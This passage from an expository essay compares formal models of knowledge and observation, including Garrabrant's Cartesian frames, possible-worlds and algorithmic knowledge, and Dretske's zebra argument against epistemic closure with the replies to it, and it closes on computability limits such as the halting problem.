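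The translation result relates these conclusions to Garrabrant's observables. Suppose the configurations are the states, π is the fixed function from states to percepts, and the agent has at least two actions and every policy based on the premise. The agent can then observe whether the image is wet. It can observe whether the configuration is in E exactly when there are no false targets, because only then does the premise determine whether the configuration is in E. In the example, the observer concludes that it is raining, but the agent can't observe whether it is.

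Bennett, Hoffman and Prakash choose a measure without reference to E or π, and call an observer ideal if its false targets together have measure zero. An ideal observer can still have false targets, just as a dart thrown at random can land exactly on a given point although the probability is zero. So even an ideal observer may be unable to observe, in Garrabrant's sense, whether its conclusion is true.

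## Models of knowledge, with and without closure

In a percept model, an agent receives a signal and then draws conclusions from it. The standard models of knowledge in logic, economics and computer science leave out the signal. They describe an agent by the possibilities that its information leaves open, so the agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. This is harmless for some purposes, but for others researchers have built models in which an agent can know some facts and miss their consequences.

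### Knowledge as truth in every open world

On the possible-worlds account, an agent knows T when T holds in every world that the agent can't tell apart from the actual one. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka gave a version of this account in 1962. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, the account is that an agent knows T if T is true in all possible worlds compatible with what the agent knows. This would be circular as an explanation of what knowledge is, but it does describe the structure of knowledge. In remarks from 1969 and 2007, included in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Epistemic Logic*, Hintikka says that knowledge divides the possible worlds into those compatible with what someone knows and those incompatible with it.

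The economist Robert Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, used partitions instead. Each person has a partition of the worlds, and in world w the person learns only which cell contains w. If P(w) is that cell, the person knows T in w when P(w) ⊆ T. The event that the person knows T is therefore

K(T) = {w ∈ W : P(w) ⊆ T}.

This is the same condition as observing *that* T, except that Aumann takes the partition as given and Garrabrant derives it from the agent's options.

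Partitions also represent what people know about each other's knowledge. Person 1 knows that person 2 knows T when T includes every cell of person 2's partition that overlaps person 1's cell. An event is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann proves that if two people start with the same probabilities and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those current probabilities are equal.

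In Aumann's example, two people consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. The one who gets heads gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and the one who gets tails gives it 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out the other's result, and both move to 1/2. The theorem thus relies on people drawing the right conclusions from what they hear. He notes that people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic errors in calculation, and so may keep disagreeing.

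With a partition, "can't tell apart" is symmetric, so if v is in the cell of w, then w is in the cell of v. Hintikka's version doesn't require this, as a review of Vincent Hendricks's book *Mainstream and Formal Epistemology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains. Suppose an alarm rings whenever it rains, and the agent draws no conclusion from silence. When it rains, the agent rules out dry weather. When it is dry, the agent considers both rain and dry weather possible. The agent then doesn't know that it is raining, and also doesn't know that it doesn't know this, because it can't rule out rain, and if it were raining the agent would know. Samet extended Aumann's theorem to agents who are ignorant of their own ignorance in this way, even though their information doesn't form a partition.

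The agent with the alarm can still follow the policy "take an umbrella if the alarm rings and otherwise leave it", as well as the reverse, because it can act differently when the alarm is silent without concluding anything from the silence. So by Garrabrant's definition it observes whether it rains, even though on a dry day it doesn't know that it is dry.

In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) define "can't tell apart" by the agent's internal state, which holds all the information the agent has access to. A run is one complete history of a system, and a point is one moment in a run. The agent knows φ at a point if φ is true at every point where the agent has the same internal state. Having the same state is a symmetric relation, so this again gives a partition. If the alarm changes a bit in the agent's memory from 0 to 1, the bit is 0 only in dry weather. On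 a dry day the agent therefore knows that it is dry, whatever it infers from the silence.

Knowledge defined by internal state satisfies the axioms of the modal logic S5. Whatever the agent knows is true, and it knows the consequences of what it knows. It also knows what it does and doesn't know. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, call this an external notion of knowledge, based on information. They warn that its properties depend subtly on what the modeller assumes about the system.

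### Logical omniscience

The proof that such knowledge is closed under consequence takes two lines:

1. If the agent knows S, then every world it can't tell apart from the actual one is in S.
2. If T follows from S, then every world in S is in T, so all of those worlds are in T too, and the agent knows T.

The proof doesn't use a partition, so it also covers the agent that ignores silence. It extends to several facts together as well. If all the open worlds are in S₁ and all are in S₂, they are all in "S₁ and S₂", so the agent knows whatever follows from the two together. Since every open world is in W, the agent also knows every truth of logic.

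The possible-worlds treatment of knowledge assumes that people know everything that follows from what they know, which is the problem of logical omniscience. Under this assumption, anyone who knows the rules of chess also knows whether White can force a win, because the answer is the same in every world with those rules. Hintikka (1989), in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, an essay first published in 1975, grants that the assumption is "obviously mistaken" and that this seems to be a grave objection to the treatment.

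Hintikka's own remedy was to allow worlds that are logically impossible but that the agent hasn't ruled out. Let p be "it rains" and q be "the street is wet". We can add a world in which "p" and "if p then q" are both true but "q" is false. Someone who hasn't put the two sentences together hasn't ruled this world out, and so knows both of them without knowing q. The two-line proof still works for the enlarged set of worlds, but q no longer follows from the two sentences in that set, because the new world is in the events for both sentences but not in the event for q.

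The modeller then has to decide, without help from logic, which sentences are true in each impossible world. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that two responses by Hintikka both fail. A third, by Cresswell, can avoid some bad results, but in Jago's view it then becomes a model in which people know sentences, which many defenders of possible worlds wanted to avoid.

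### Knowledge that a machine doesn't have to derive

Closure is less troubling if knowing something doesn't involve reasoning. *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) contrasts two accounts of what it means for a machine to know a fact. On the account usual in AI at the time, the machine stores the fact as a sentence in a formal language, or can derive that sentence from others it stores. On the situated-automata account, the machine's knowledge depends on how its state relates to the state of its environment over time. *The Synthesis of Digital Machines With Provable Epistemic Properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) defines this relation as a correlation. A machine can then satisfy the S5 axioms without storing any sentences.

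For example, suppose a water tank has a float switch that closes only when the water is at least a metre deep. While the switch is closed, its state carries the information that the water is at least a metre deep. It also carries the information that the water is at least half a metre deep, because the switch is never closed in shallower water. The engineer, not the switch, does the inference, and can use it to prove that a pump never runs dry if it needs half a metre of water and runs only while the switch is closed.

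Rosenschein and Kaelbling's method for building agents divides the work in the same way. According to the survey section *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, a designer specifies an agent in a logic of knowledge and then compiles the specification into a digital machine. The machine contains no symbolic expressions, and the designer can prove a limit on its response time.

Halpern, Moses and Vardi defend closure in a similar way in *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994). When a designer ascribes knowledge to the parts of a system, the model does not require those parts to compute what they know or answer questions about it. This notion of knowledge has proved useful for analysing distributed systems, in which several computers exchange messages.

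But they also give an example where it does not match what a machine does. Computer A keeps sending a message to computer B until B acknowledges it. Before the acknowledgement arrives, A may receive something from a third computer, C, that C could not have sent unless B already had the message. From then on, A knows by its state that B has the message. But A would normally keep sending until the acknowledgement arrives, because its designer gave it no other test. When designers say "once A knows that B has received the message, A stops sending", they often mean that A has received the acknowledgement, not just that A's state implies B has the message.

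The situated-automata account works better for proving what is true whenever a machine is in a given state than for predicting what the machine will do, since the logical consequences of its state may not affect its behaviour.

### A recorder that makes no use of its footage

The gap is widest in a machine that stores information and never uses it. Suppose a recorder films the street and can light either a green lamp or a red one. Its footage always shows whether it is raining, but nothing connects the footage to the lamps:

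| | rain | dry |
|---|---|---|
| green lamp | rain, green | dry, green |
| red lamp | rain, red | dry, red |

The recorder's internal state includes the footage, so judged by that state, it knows whether it is raining. It doesn't observe this by Garrabrant's definition, because its matrix has the same form as that of the umbrella agent that can't see the weather. If a technician connects the lamps to the footage, the recorder can also light green in the rain and red in dry weather, or the reverse. It then observes whether it is raining, although the footage hasn't changed.

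Conversely, an agent can observe an event without knowing whether it happened. A lamp that is always green and has no camera observes every event, like the powerless bystander, but it knows nothing about the rain because its state is the same in all weather.

The two notions are closer when the agent has a real choice. Suppose that each option assigns an action to every internal state the agent might be in just before it acts, and that each world records the action. Suppose also that two options each assign the same action to every state, and that those two actions differ. Then, by the same argument as for percepts, the agent can observe whether T only if its state settles whether T. The recorder example shows that the state can settle whether T without making T observable. If the agent's options also include every function from internal states to actions, it can observe everything about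 its surroundings that its state settles.

What the recorder knows by its state depends on the time of that state. After it has lit the green lamp, its memory may contain a note that it did so, and it then knows by its state that the lit lamp is green. It can never observe this, because it controls which lamp is lit.

What an agent knows also depends on where the modeller draws its boundary. Halpern and colleagues note that the way to split a system into agents and environment depends on the system. The recorder knows about the rain if the modeller counts the memory card as part of the recorder, but not if the card is part of the environment. The matrix is the same in either case, since moving the boundary doesn't connect the card to the lamps.

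### Agents that miss consequences

Several models drop closure, and they differ in which inferences they keep. To compare them, suppose someone tells an agent "it rains" (p) and "if it rains, the street is wet" (if p then q). Let r be an unrelated statement, "the shop is open". Three sentences follow from what the agent has heard:

- q, which requires combining the two sentences;
- "p or r", which follows from the first alone but brings in a new subject;
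- "p and (if p then q)", which only joins the two sentences.

On the possible-worlds account, the agent knows all three.

Hector Levesque's 1984 logic separates implicit belief, which is closed under consequence, from explicit belief, which is not. Explicit belief depends on situations, which, unlike possible worlds, may leave a statement without a truth value or make it both true and false. The agent explicitly believes whatever is true in every situation that fits its beliefs.

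In this logic, "if p then q" means "not p or q". In some situations, p is both true and false, and q is not true. Both sentences the agent heard, p and "if p then q", are true in such a situation, the second because "not p" is true. Since q is not true there, the agent doesn't explicitly believe q. It does believe "p or r", which is true whenever p is, and it believes the two sentences joined by "and".

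There is a quick test for such beliefs when the sentences are in a standard form, with "and" joining clauses made with "or". For each clause of the sentence in question, we look for a clause among the agent's beliefs whose parts all occur in it. Here the agent's clauses are "p" and "not p or q". The clause "p or r" contains all of "p", so it passes. The clause "q" contains neither "p" nor all of "not p or q", so it fails. Halpern and colleagues report that an algorithm based on Levesque's logic gives only correct answers for sentences in this form and runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. The algorithm misses some consequences, and no known method finds all of them in polynomial time.

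Levesque's agent is therefore still a perfect reasoner, but in a weaker logic. It never misses a step that the logic allows, however long the sentences are.

An agent can also miss a consequence because it lacks awareness. Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, propose that an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. In the full version of the paper (1988), each state has a set of sentences that the agent is aware of, and the agent explicitly believes a sentence if it is aware of the sentence and implicitly believes it. Giordani, in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, describes this as the standard approach and proposes an alternative.

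An agent that has thought about rain and wet streets but never about the shop is aware of every sentence built from p and q, and of none that mentions r. It believes q but not "p or r", the reverse of Levesque's agent. More generally, if being aware of a sentence always includes being aware of its parts, an agent that believes p and "if p then q" also believes q. Without a rule like this, the awareness set can be any set of sentences, and none of the three inferences is guaranteed.

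Awareness doesn't explain why people fail to see what follows from things they have thought about. A mathematician in 1900 who was aware of Fermat's last theorem would have explicitly believed it, since the theorem is true in every possible world. The modeller can avoid this by leaving the theorem out of the awareness set until the mathematician has a proof, but then "aware" means something closer to "has worked out".

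Fagin and Halpern also describe an agent as a "society of minds", with separate clusters of beliefs that may contradict each other. Each cluster is closed under consequence, and the agent believes whatever is in at least one cluster. If p is in one cluster and "if p then q" is in another, the agent believes "p or r", which follows from p. It believes neither q nor the conjunction of p and "if p then q", because no single cluster contains either.

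Kurt Konolige's 1984 thesis, *A Deduction Model of Belief and Its Logics*, models belief without possible worlds. An agent has a base set of sentences and a set of inference rules, and it believes whatever it can derive from the base set using those rules. Suppose the base set contains p and "if p then q". If the agent's only rule is modus ponens, which derives q from those two sentences, it believes q but not "p and (if p then q)". If its only rule were to join sentences with "and", it would believe that conjunction but not q.

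The rules limit which kinds of steps the agent can take, but not how many. If we add "if q then s", "if s then t" and a thousand more sentences like them, an agent with modus ponens believes the last conclusion in the chain. The model also needs an account of ignorance. We can't show that an agent doesn't believe q just by showing that q doesn't follow from the beliefs we have listed, because the agent might have others. Konolige's thesis therefore includes a theory of how to limit the information available to the agent.

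Kaplan and Schubert (2000) replace the rules with any finite computation that meets certain constraints. Under these constraints, one agent can work out another's beliefs by simulating its reasoning. Researchers in 2026 were still developing this separation between stored beliefs and reasoning. One approach gives each of several agents a function from the sentences it stores to the sentences it concludes, and this function may be incomplete or wrong. Such an agent could hear that the street is wet and that rain makes streets wet, and wrongly conclude that it has rained.

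### Knowledge as the output of an algorithm

Algorithmic knowledge, the approach of Halpern and colleagues, also treats the reasoning method as part of the agent. The agent's internal state has two parts, an algorithm A and local data ℓ. Given a sentence φ and the data, the algorithm returns "Yes", "No" or "?". "No" means that the agent doesn't know φ, not that φ is false, and "?" means that it can't work out whether it knows φ. The agent has algorithmic knowledge of φ exactly when

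A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes".

The algorithm has to be part of the state. If the agent only had to be able to run a correct algorithm, the requirement would be too easy to meet because for any sentence, either the algorithm that always answers "Yes" or the one that always answers "No" is correct. An agent that could run both but didn't know which to trust wouldn't know whether the sentence was true.

In the rain example, the data are p and "if p then q". If the algorithm only looks up stored sentences, it returns "?" for all three consequences. If it also tries modus ponens once, it returns "Yes" for q. The definition also allows an algorithm that returns "Yes" for "not q", so the modeller has to add a condition. An algorithm is sound if it answers "Yes" only when the agent has state-based knowledge of the sentence and "No" only when the agent doesn't. It is complete if it never answers "?". With a sound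 and complete algorithm, algorithmic knowledge is the same as state-based knowledge, so the agent is again logically omniscient.

The table shows how the models treat the three consequences. Each row fixes the details as in the examples above:

| Model | q | "p or r" | "p and (if p then q)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| possible worlds | yes | yes | yes |
| Levesque's explicit belief | no | yes | yes |
| awareness of p and q but not r | yes | no | yes |
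| the two sentences in separate clusters | no | yes | no |
| deduction with modus ponens only | yes | no | no |
| algorithm that looks up stored sentences | no | no | no |

Halpern and colleagues show that their framework can reproduce several of the others. For Konolige's model, they put the base sentences in the data and the rules in the algorithm. This works if some algorithm can always decide whether a sentence is derivable. For Levesque's model, the algorithm returns "Yes" when his logic supports the sentence and "?" otherwise. If we count an agent as aware of a sentence when its algorithm gives a definite answer, and the algorithm is sound, then algorithmic knowledge is state-based knowledge plus awareness, as in Fagin and Halpern's definition.

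Without constraints on the algorithm, algorithmic knowledge has no interesting logical properties of its own, so the framework yields no predictions until the modeller specifies how the agent reasons. Algorithmic knowledge is still linked to state-based knowledge, because the algorithm and the data are both part of the agent's state, which therefore determines what the algorithm will answer. An agent that can't derive q thus knows, in the state-based sense, that it has no algorithmic knowledge of q, although it may have no way to compute that either.

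Dividing the state in two also separates two ways of being better informed. In blackjack, a novice and an expert who see the same cards may use very different algorithms to decide whether to draw another. An expert who remembers cards from earlier rounds also has better data. With an encrypted message, everyone can have the same data. The message and the public encryption method may together determine the text, so anyone who intercepts the message knows the text in the sense that it follows from their state. But only someone with the secret key has an efficient way to read it.

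Halpern and colleagues point out that a secret key could count as data or as part of the decryption algorithm, depending on the application. The modeller no longer has to decide where the sensor ends, but does have to decide what counts as information and what counts as reasoning.

A Cartesian frame doesn't need this division, but unlike the models based on sentences, it can't represent an agent that has both p and "if p then q" and fails to conclude q. If both sentences are observable, then so is "p and q", because observables are closed under Boolean combinations. The agent can therefore act on q whenever both sentences are true.

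## Whether seeing extends to what follows from what is seen

In the models of knowledge that drop closure, an agent misses a consequence because it hasn't worked it out or has never thought about it. The philosopher Fred Dretske denied closure for a different reason. He thought someone can see that one thing is so, know that a second thing follows from it, and still neither see nor know that the second is so. If he is right, partitions are a poor model of seeing, because an agent with a partition observes that every consequence of what it observes is true.

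### The zebra and the painted mule

Dretske's *Epistemic Operators* (1970) studies phrases that turn one statement into another, such as "it is true that" and "it is strange that". Everything that follows from a true statement is also true, but a strange fact can have consequences that aren't strange. It is strange that tomatoes are growing in an apple tree, but not that physical objects are growing there. Dretske places "knows that" and "sees that" between these extremes. In his view, someone who knows or sees that P and Q also knows or sees that Q, and someone who knows or sees that P also knows or sees that P or Q, but this doesn't hold for every consequence.

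Dretske sets aside failures of reasoning by assuming that everyone knows what follows from what. In his example, a visitor takes her son to the zoo, sees striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras", and tells him that they are zebras. Most people would say she knows this. If the animals are zebras, they aren't mules that the zoo has painted to look like zebras. But painted mules would look the same to her, and she hasn't asked the staff or examined the animals closely. She may reasonably think such a trick unlikely, but Dretske says she still doesn't know that the animals aren't painted mules.

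A sceptic would conclude that she doesn't know they are zebras either. Someone who argues like the philosopher G. E. Moore would conclude that she does know they aren't painted mules, since she knows they are zebras. Both arguments rely on closure. Dretske rejects it, so he can agree with the sceptic that she doesn't know they aren't painted mules and still hold, with common sense, that she knows they are zebras.

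Dretske thinks that knowing something requires ruling out only the relevant alternatives, which are those that might have come about in the existing circumstances if things had been different. He admits he may not be able to make this definition more precise. In an ordinary zoo, the pen might have held giraffes, which the visitor can tell from zebras by looking. Dretske compares this with explanation. Brenda is full, which explains why she didn't order dessert and eat it. It doesn't explain why she didn't order dessert and throw it at the waiter, although that also follows from her not ordering any. He calls this argument from analogy weak, but thinks it is revealing.

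### Seeing and other ways of knowing

Dretske argued in *Seeing and Knowing* (1969) that someone can see that the roses are wilted without seeing that they are roses. In *The Case against Closure* (2014), he recalls that the book introduced the word "protoknowledge" for facts that must be true if what someone perceives is true, but that she can't perceive to be true.

For example, a guest at a wine tasting looks at a bottle and sees that there is some wine left. She can't see that the liquid isn't coloured water, which would look the same. She tasted it a few minutes ago, so she knows that it isn't coloured water.

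The guest knows both facts, so her case shows only that seeing isn't closed, which a defender of closure for knowledge can accept. To show that knowledge isn't closed either, Dretske argues that some consequences, which he calls heavyweight implications, can't be known by any means. On his view, a visitor can see that there are cookies in a jar, but not that there is a material world. She doesn't learn this from being told that her tyre is flat either, although tyres are material objects. Similarly, she can remember what she had for breakfast, but not that the past is real.

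The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Closure Principle* calls this the argument from nonclosure of knowledge modes. Showing that each mode of knowing fails closure isn't enough to show that knowledge does, because one mode may supply what another misses, as taste does for the guest. Dretske must therefore also claim that no other source provides the missing knowledge of heavyweight implications.

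### Conclusive reasons and information

Dretske's theory of knowledge leads to the same result. A reason R for believing P is conclusive if R wouldn't hold unless P were true. The look of the jar is a conclusive reason to believe that it contains cookies, because the jar would look different without them, but not to believe that it doesn't contain papier-mâché fakes, because fakes would look the same.

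One of the two claims can be true while the other is false, because they concern different imagined situations. To judge the first, we imagine the situation most similar to the actual one in which the jar has no cookies, and in that situation the jar is empty. To judge the second, we imagine that someone has put fake cookies in it.

Dretske applies the same reasoning to measuring instruments. A pointer at 5 on a working meter indicates that the quantity is 5, but it doesn't indicate that the meter isn't misreading a quantity of 2 as 5. Anyone who wants to know whether the meter is misleading has to check something other than the pointer.

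Dretske describes his book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) as the information-theoretic successor to his theory of conclusive reasons. Whether a theory based on information also violates closure depends on how it defines carrying information. Suppose a signal carries the information that T when the probability of T, given the signal, is 1. Any consequence of T is at least as probable as T, so the signal also carries the information that the consequence is true. We can call such a consequence nested in T.

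On this definition, the meter can't carry the information that the quantity is 5 without also carrying the information that the meter isn't misrepresenting a 2. If the probabilities allow for faulty meters, a pointer at 5 doesn't make it certain that the quantity is 5. If they rule out faulty meters, the pointer makes both certain. Dretske's verdict on the meter therefore requires a different definition, such as one based on what would happen if the quantity weren't 5.

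Dretske distinguishes between carrying information and knowing, but this distinction doesn't reconcile nested information with a denial of closure in the zebra case. His example is a man looking at a red barn in an area with fake barns, none of them red. The man's experience carries the information that this is a barn, because only real barns there look like red barns. But if its colour plays no part in causing his belief, he doesn't know that it is a barn. In the zebra case, if the striped look did carry the information that the animal isn't a painted mule, a visitor who inferred this from the stripes would be basing her belief on the right feature.

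### Replies that keep closure

In *Skepticism, Relevant Alternatives, and Deductive Closure*, Stine (1976) accepts that knowledge requires ruling out only relevant alternatives, but argues that this supports closure. She keeps the set of alternatives the same from premise to conclusion, because changing it midway would be "akin to equivocation". On her view, if painted mules aren't relevant, the visitor knows both that the animal is a zebra and that it isn't a painted mule. The visitor needs no evidence for the second claim, because people simply know many things they take for granted.

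Stine grants that it sounds odd to say that the visitor knows this. Saying that someone knows P usually suggests that the opposite of P is a serious possibility. But a statement can be misleading and still be true, as when someone who knows that his wife is in the kitchen says that she is in the kitchen or the bedroom.

Stine also has a stricter test for relevance than Dretske. She counts an alternative as relevant only if there is some reason to think that it is true, not merely that it could be true. To illustrate how hard it is to apply any such test, she uses an example that Alvin Goldman attributes to Carl Ginet. Henry sees a barn in a region that, unknown to him, is full of papier-mâché copies. The possibility of a copy is then relevant, and Henry doesn't know that he is looking at a barn. If the only copies are in Sweden, the possibility is probably irrelevant, but Stine thinks this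 case is less clear.

In *Elusive knowledge*, Lewis (1996) does allow the alternatives to change during the argument. On his definition, someone knows P if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which P is false, except those that we are properly ignoring. Her evidence eliminates a possibility if her experience or memory would be different in it. "We" are the people discussing what she knows, and we may never properly ignore the possibility that is actually the case.

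In everyday conversation, we can truly say that someone knows she has hands, since we ignore the possibility that a demon is deceiving a handless person. Once we mention the demon, we no longer ignore that possibility, so we can't truly say either that she knows there is no such deception or that she knows she has hands. Closure holds if we judge both claims by the standards of the same conversation. Lewis says that Dretske noticed something real but mistook a change of context for a failure of logic.

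Dretske replies that Lewis's kind of theory keeps closure but makes it useless where it matters, and he calls this a backhanded way of denying closure. Anyone who uses closure to infer that no demon is deceiving her raises the possibility of a demon, and so loses the knowledge she started from.

John Hawthorne, who defends closure in the same exchange, concentrates on what Dretske has to give up. Hawthorne's version of closure requires someone to deduce Q competently from P and to keep knowing P throughout. In terms of the zebra, his main argument has three steps:

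1. The visitor knows that the animal is a zebra.
2. "It is a zebra" is equivalent to "it is a zebra and not a painted mule". If she deduces the second from the first, she knows the second.
3. Someone who knows "P and Q" is in a position to know Q. So the visitor can know that the animal isn't a painted mule.

Hawthorne expects Dretske to accept the second step, since two equivalent statements are false in exactly the same situations and a reason that is conclusive for one is conclusive for the other. Dretske therefore has to reject the third step. But in *Epistemic Operators* he had called it fairly obvious that someone who knows P and Q knows Q. In his reply to Hawthorne he admits that the costs are significant, but says we had better learn to live without this principle as well as closure if the only alternative is scepticism.

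Hawthorne also shows that conclusive reasons don't separate ordinary consequences from heavyweight ones. Suppose a man eats a small portion of salmon and knows that he has eaten less than one pound, but eating 14 pounds would have made him hallucinate that he had eaten very little. He has a conclusive reason to believe that he has eaten less than one pound, but not that he has eaten less than 14 pounds. Conversely, a man with a headache has a conclusive reason to believe "I have a headache and I am not a brain in a vat", since if that were false, it would be because he had no headache. Dretske concedes that his theory doesn't sort the cases as neatly as he would like. This is a serious weakness, because closure fails even for claims that have nothing to do with scepticism.

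### The zebra in a Cartesian frame

None of these philosophers uses Cartesian frames, but Garrabrant's definitions can be applied to their example. Suppose the pen holds a zebra or a lion, and the visitor tells her son either "zebra" or "lion". Each world specifies the animal and what she says. Her answer can depend on the animal's appearance in any way, so she has four options, as in the umbrella frame C₂. She observes whether the animal is a zebra. "Not a painted mule" holds in every world, so it is the event W, which she also observes.

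Now add a column for a painted mule. The visitor still has four options, and each of them gives the same answer for a zebra and a painted mule:

| Option | Zebra | Painted mule | Lion |
|---|---|---|---|
| always say "zebra" | "zebra" | "zebra" | "zebra" |
| always say "lion" | "lion" | "lion" | "lion" |
| say "zebra" if it has stripes, otherwise "lion" | "zebra" | "zebra" | "lion" |
| say "lion" if it has stripes, otherwise "zebra" | "lion" | "lion" | "zebra" |

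No option separates the zebra from the painted mule, just as the gauge doesn't distinguish snow from sun. She therefore can't observe whether the animal is a zebra, or whether it is a painted mule. When she looks at a real zebra, she observes only that it is one or the other.

In the first frame she observes both that the animal is a zebra and that it isn't a painted mule, and in the second she observes neither. Closure for observing *that* holds in each frame. It seems to fail only if we take "she observes that it is a zebra" from the first frame and "she doesn't observe that it isn't a painted mule" from the second. Lewis describes this change of frame, and Stine forbids it. If the modeller treats painted mules as possible but irrelevant, by removing only their column, the agent observes both facts again.

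Dretske could object that the first frame attributes too much to the visitor's eyesight. With her eyes shut, she would have only the first two options, but she would still observe that the animal isn't a painted mule, because every frame makes W observable. This fact counts as an observation only because the modeller left out the alternative. Dretske similarly calls it "verbal hocus pocus" to count heavyweight implications as known when we have no identifiable way of knowing them.

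He could also object that a frame uses the same columns to test every event, whereas the alternatives in his theory depend on the statement. We can represent his view in a single model with all three animals by giving each statement its own relevant alternatives:

| Statement | Relevant alternative | Do the stripes rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| It is a zebra | lion | yes |
| It is not a painted mule | painted mule | no |
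| It is a zebra and not a painted mule | lion | yes |

If seeing that a statement is true means ruling out its relevant alternatives, the visitor sees that the animal is a zebra but not that it isn't a painted mule. The alternatives relevant to each statement don't change during the argument. "The animal is a zebra" is equivalent to "the animal is a zebra and isn't a painted mule", so both have the same relevant alternative. The model therefore also implies that the visitor sees that the combined statement is true but not that its second part is, a result Hawthorne finds implausible.

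The frames therefore don't refute Dretske, since their definition already excludes alternatives that vary with the statement. But seeing something in his sense doesn't guarantee that the visitor can act on it. If the modeller includes the painted mule, the visitor can't follow the policy "say 'zebra' if it is a zebra and 'lion' if it isn't", even though Dretske would say she sees that the animal is a zebra.

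## Consequences that cannot be computed or cost too much

The zoo visitor can't respond to a painted mule because it looks the same to her as a zebra. In other cases, an agent's evidence settles a question, but the agent can't act on the answer. Working out the answer may take more memory or time than the agent has, or there may be no procedure for doing so.

### How many policies observation requires

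Suppose an agent receives n inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs either 0 or 1. The environment can produce any pattern of inputs, and each world includes both the inputs and the output. The agent's options include "always output 0" and "always output 1".

If this agent observes every input, it must have every possible policy. Any set T of input patterns is a Boolean combination of the inputs, so by the closure theorem T is observable. The agent therefore has an option that outputs 1 for patterns in T and 0 for all others. There are 2ⁿ patterns and two possible outputs for each, which makes 2^(2ⁿ) policies. This count follows from Garrabrant's definition and theorem, though he doesn't give it himself.

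| Inputs | Patterns | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

If a million bits describe the agent completely, it has at most 2^1,000,000 options, one for each way of setting the bits. It needs an option for each policy, which means 2^524,288 options to observe 19 inputs and 2^1,048,576 to observe 20, so it can observe at most 19. With a billion bits, it could observe at most 29. A black-and-white camera with 10 × 10 pixels has 100 inputs, and an agent would need about 10³⁰ bits to observe them all.

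The limit depends on how many patterns can occur, not on how many wires lead into the agent. If the modeller assumes that the camera produces only 1,000 different images, there are 2^1,000 policies, and a million bits can store a list of the images with an output for each.

Rohin Shah, who summarised Garrabrant's series for other AI safety researchers, points out that under this criterion one missing policy is enough to make an event unobservable. Shah compares observables to the inputs of a neural network. If we think of the network as choosing its own parameters, it can make its output depend on its inputs in any way.

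By the count above, no network of fixed size can do this for long inputs. A network with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each observes at most 43 binary inputs. It can still make good use of a whole page of text, because that requires only a tiny fraction of the possible policies, but under the definition it doesn't observe the whole page.

### Restricting the policies

Garrabrant suggests that future work could require only a restricted class of conditional policies, such as continuous ones. This might extend his theory to games in which each player chooses a probability while knowing the other's. Suppose the first player copies the second's probability of playing heads, while the second always plays heads if the first's probability is below one half and always plays tails otherwise. No pair of probabilities fits both policies. If both policies must be continuous, meaning that neither jumps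 from one probability to another, some pair always fits.

Restricting the policies can break closure. For example, a circuit controls a lamp with two switches. It gives each switch a number of points, adds the points of the switches that are up, and lights the lamp if the total reaches a threshold.

| When the lamp should light | Points for switch 1 | Points for switch 2 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
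| both switches are up | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| at least one is up | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| only switch 1 is up | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| only switch 2 is up | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| exactly one is up | impossible | impossible | impossible |

For the lamp to light when exactly one switch is up, each switch alone would have to reach the threshold. The threshold would also have to be above zero, to keep the lamp off when both switches are down. But then both switches together would also reach the threshold, and the lamp would wrongly light when both are up. The circuit can follow 14 of the 16 possible policies, all except this one and its opposite.

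Suppose we say the circuit can respond to an event if it can light the lamp exactly when the event happens, and can also light it exactly when the event doesn't happen. The circuit can then respond to "only switch 1 is up" and to "only switch 2 is up", but not to "exactly one switch is up", which is the "or" of the two. Garrabrant's closure proof doesn't apply, because it adds a second condition to a policy that is already conditional, while responding to an event in this sense only requires choosing between "always on" and "always off".

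Garrabrant's own definition keeps closure, but under it the circuit observes only the two trivial events, the empty event and W. To observe switch 1, the circuit would need a policy that follows "on if switch 2 is up" when switch 1 is up, and "on if switch 2 is down" when switch 1 is down. That policy lights the lamp exactly when the switches are in the same position, and it is one of the two policies the circuit lacks. The other nontrivial events fail in a similar way. The modeller can either say that the circuit observes 14 events about the switches and lose closure under "or", or keep closure and say that it observes only the two trivial events.

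### Whether a program halts

An agent cannot compute some consequences of its observations, however much memory it has. Suppose the environment picks a computer program, and the agent reads its code and has to answer "halts" or "runs forever". The code determines the right answer. By the result for percept models, an agent that can follow every function from codes to answers observes whether the program halts.

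A machine can follow only computable policies, which are those that some program can carry out. No computable policy gives the right answer for every program, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. To prove it, suppose a computable policy g were always right. We could then write a program D that runs g on D's own code, runs forever if g outputs "halts", and halts if g outputs "runs forever". In both cases g is wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption that g is always right.

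This argument resembles the proof that an agent can't observe whether it has an umbrella, but here the agent has no influence over whether the program halts, so no column is mixed. The obstacle is that no machine can compute the function that gives all the right answers, even though that function exists.

If the agent's options are all the computable policies, it can observe exactly those events about the program that a machine can decide. It can observe whether the program halts within any given number of steps, such as 1,000, by running it for that long. "The program halts" is the infinite "or" of these events, but it isn't observable.

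These limits apply only when the agent must handle arbitrary programs. If the environment picks from a finite list of programs, a stored list of answers is enough, and one such list is correct even if nobody knows which one. If the environment always picks the same program, that program halts in every world or in none, so every agent trivially observes whether it halts. Halpern and colleagues avoid a similar oddity by making the algorithm part of the agent's state.

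### Confirming without refuting

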